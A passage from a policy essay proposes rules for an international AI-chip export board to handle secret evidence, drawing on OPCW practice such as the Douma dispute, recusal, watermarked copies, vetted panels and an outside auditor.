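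The United Nations (2020) circulated the remarks of a dissenting speaker, who claimed that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. The OPCW answers that Inspector B agreed to the interim report in writing, that neither inspector saw all the evidence, and that the team did most of its analysis in the last seven months, after their involvement had ended. Much of the evidence is in the published reports, and in 2023 another OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The dissenters' case therefore looks weak. But in 2019 a government that had not seen the whole file had to decide which inspectors to believe. A chip board would face the same choice if its inspectors disagreed about whether a data centre's records were genuine.

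The inquiry into the leak was not fully independent either. According to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020), the organisation's deputy head led it with help from two outside investigators. That followed the rules, and there is no evidence that she was unfair, but she was investigating people who had embarrassed the organisation she helped to run. Somebody outside the secretariat could have examined both the leak and the inspectors' objections, which would have given the inspectors a lawful way to raise those objections.

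### Recusal and the right of reply

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters majority. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision, but they can usually vote on other matters. In April 2018, for example, Russia and Britain both voted on Russia's proposal for a joint inquiry into the Salisbury poisoning. The proposal lost by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

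A chip board could let the accused state and the state that supplied the evidence speak on the case but not vote on it. The United States would object, because it would probably supply most of the evidence and so lose its vote most often. But it would still decide its own export licences, while an accused state would have no comparable power.

The recusal rule would need limits, because smuggled servers may pass through several countries. If every country on the route had to step aside, one case could remove most of a region's importing states from the vote. It would be enough to bar all the countries on the route from reading the secret file, and to bar only the state facing a penalty and its accuser from voting.

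The accused state should receive the specific claim against it, and the board should circulate the state's reply with the finding. Syria responded in a similar way after the briefing on the Douma leaks, submitting questions and asking the OPCW to publish them (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020). The OPCW published them with its response, so members could read the objections in Syria's own words without getting the underlying file.

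### Marked copies and release dates

The OPCW numbers each copy of a Highly Protected document and records who receives it. A leaker can cut off the copy number, so a secretariat could also vary the wording for each delegation. If a report has 20 places where either of two phrases would do, the secretariat can choose between them at random, which gives 2^20, or about a million, possible versions.

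If a newspaper then quotes enough text to reveal ten of the choices, an innocent delegation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all. On a 35-member board, with one guilty delegation, the expected number of false matches is

34 / 2^10 = 0.03

A shorter quotation that reveals only three choices would match about four innocent delegations (34 / 2^3 = 4.25).

A leaker can avoid detection by paraphrasing, and two delegations that compare their copies can find and remove about half the marks. A match identifies only the copy, which somebody may have stolen from the delegation that received it, so it would justify an inquiry but not punishment. The secretariat must vary only the phrasing, because all members have to vote on the same evidence.

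Release dates would let members check old decisions. At the OPCW, a classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that provided the information sets a limit. A chip board could instead set a date for releasing each item to all members, and require the owner to justify any extension. Orders might be released after twelve months, but an informant's name should have no release date.

### Clearances, staff and penalties

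A cleared committee needs members whom both supplier and importing states can accept. In NATO, each government vets its own nationals, which works reasonably well among allies. But a supplier state is unlikely to rely on vetting by a government it suspects, and few importing states would let an American agency question their diplomats about personal debts.

The OPCW's commission suggests a compromise. A chip board could keep a list of 20 people, four from each of five regions, all vetted by the secretariat. In each case, the state supplying the evidence and the accused state could each strike one name per region. This would leave at least two names per region, and the secretariat would draw one from each region by lot to form a panel of five. Neither state could choose the panel, but each could remove the person it feared most in every region. A state that feared two people from the same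 region could strike only one of them.

Panel members would have to keep the evidence from their own governments, and each government would be answerable if its member leaked it. The OPCW has a similar rule for the observer whom an accusing state may send on a surprise inspection. That state is fully responsible for how the observer handles secrets, and must have legal penalties available for mishandling them.

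Employing staff from importing states would make it harder for a few supplier states to influence which tips the secretariat pursues. It would also give access to the files to more people with relatives and careers in countries under suspicion. American and Dutch staff would have the same conflict of interest in cases about American or Dutch companies. A sensible rule would bar all staff from cases about their own country and require two analysts from different regions to sign each assessment.

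The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state's activities. A chip board could do the same for routine declarations, but in a smuggling case the notice would reveal that an investigation was under way.

Governments can be penalized, though the main precedent concerns the use of chemical weapons rather than a leak. In July 2020 the Executive Council considered the secretariat's finding that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in 2017, its first formal accusation of this kind against a member, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Syria did not meet the Council's demands, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended its voting rights.

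A chip board could use a milder penalty for leaks. If an independent panel found that a government had leaked, its nationals could lose their places on the list of 20 for two years, but the government would keep its vote and still receive findings. A supplier state might not care much about losing access to files it wrote itself, so it should also lose the right to strike names. The penalties have to apply to suppliers too, because an official in Washington who tells a newspaper about a suspected warehouse can warn the smugglers as effectively as a local policeman can.

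### An auditor for the secretariat's evidence

The OPCW's internal oversight office audits how the secretariat handles confidential information. A chip board would need an outside auditor with a wider task. The auditor would read the evidence behind a finding, including any the secretariat had rejected, and tell members whether it supports the conclusion. Inspectors who disagreed with a finding could take their objections to the auditor instead of publishing them online.

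In December 2009 the Security Council created a similar office, an Ombudsperson who reviews requests to come off its al-Qaeda sanctions list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, including secret material from those that have agreed to show it, and recommends whether a person should stay on the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously disagrees or refers the case to the Council. Yassin Kadi, the businessman who won his case in the European Union's court, came off the UN list in 2012 after such a review.

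Governments could refuse to show a chip auditor their most sensitive material, as they can with the Ombudsperson. The auditor should then say that the evidence was unavailable, so that members know the finding has not passed the test. To make the appointment credible, the rules could require approval by a majority of supplier states and a separate majority of importing states.

### Where suppliers and importing states disagree

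Supplier states have a strong argument for letting only the secretariat see the evidence. If a leak kills a source or ends an interception, they bear the loss and may never learn who leaked. The record at the IAEA suggests that governments share more when protection improves. Suppliers can also refuse a licence without disclosing their reasons, an option importing states lack, and each additional reader of the evidence makes that option more attractive. If suppliers stopped submitting intelligence, importing states would still have a vote on the board, but these cases would never reach it. Most delegates would also be poor judges of an intercepted message, so they might learn more from a professional assessment than from the original.

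Importing states can object that a vote means little if they can't see the evidence. They would share the blame for cutting off another country's chips because of a file they had never seen. The forged letters about uranium from Niger show that governments can pass on bad evidence, and the IAEA exposed the forgery only because it had the complete documents. Secrecy also lets supplier states set the agenda, because they would submit few files on their allies. Meanwhile, supplier states would read importing states' declarations in full. Leaving the assessment to professional staff may not settle disputes either, since OPCW inspectors disagreed about what happened in Douma in 2018.

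Despite these arguments, supplier and importing states disagree less about access than about what the board may do when the decisive evidence has to stay secret. An importing state seldom needs to know an informant's name, and a supplier state loses little by telling the board how many chips inspectors failed to find. But when the evidence is secret, suppliers would want a finding by the secretariat to be enough for a penalty, while importing states would want to see proof first.

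Both might accept a rule that secret evidence can trigger an inspection but cannot justify a penalty by itself. In the invented case of the 4,000 accelerators, the secretariat could send inspectors because of a tip that nobody else had read. If they found 3,400 chips missing, the board would vote on that finding and on the importing state's explanation. If the state refused the inspection, the board would vote on the refusal.

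In some cases there would be nothing left to inspect, for example because the firm had closed and its chips had gone abroad. The panel of five could then read the file, and the board could impose a penalty only if at least four panel members found the evidence sufficient and the auditor agreed. Suppliers would lose cases that depended on a source too sensitive to reveal even to the panel, though they could still refuse licences on their own authority. Importing states would have to accept that the panel had read a file they could not see, but they would have helped choose its members.

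Suppliers could still set the agenda under that rule, because even full access to every file would not reveal cases that nobody had reported. To address this, the board could have the secretariat pick the sites for a fixed share of its inspections, perhaps a third, at random from all large data centres and distributors, including those in supplier states. Random inspections need no intelligence, so they put no source at risk. But they would bring foreign inspectors into American data centres, which the US government might find harder to accept than any of the secrecy rules.
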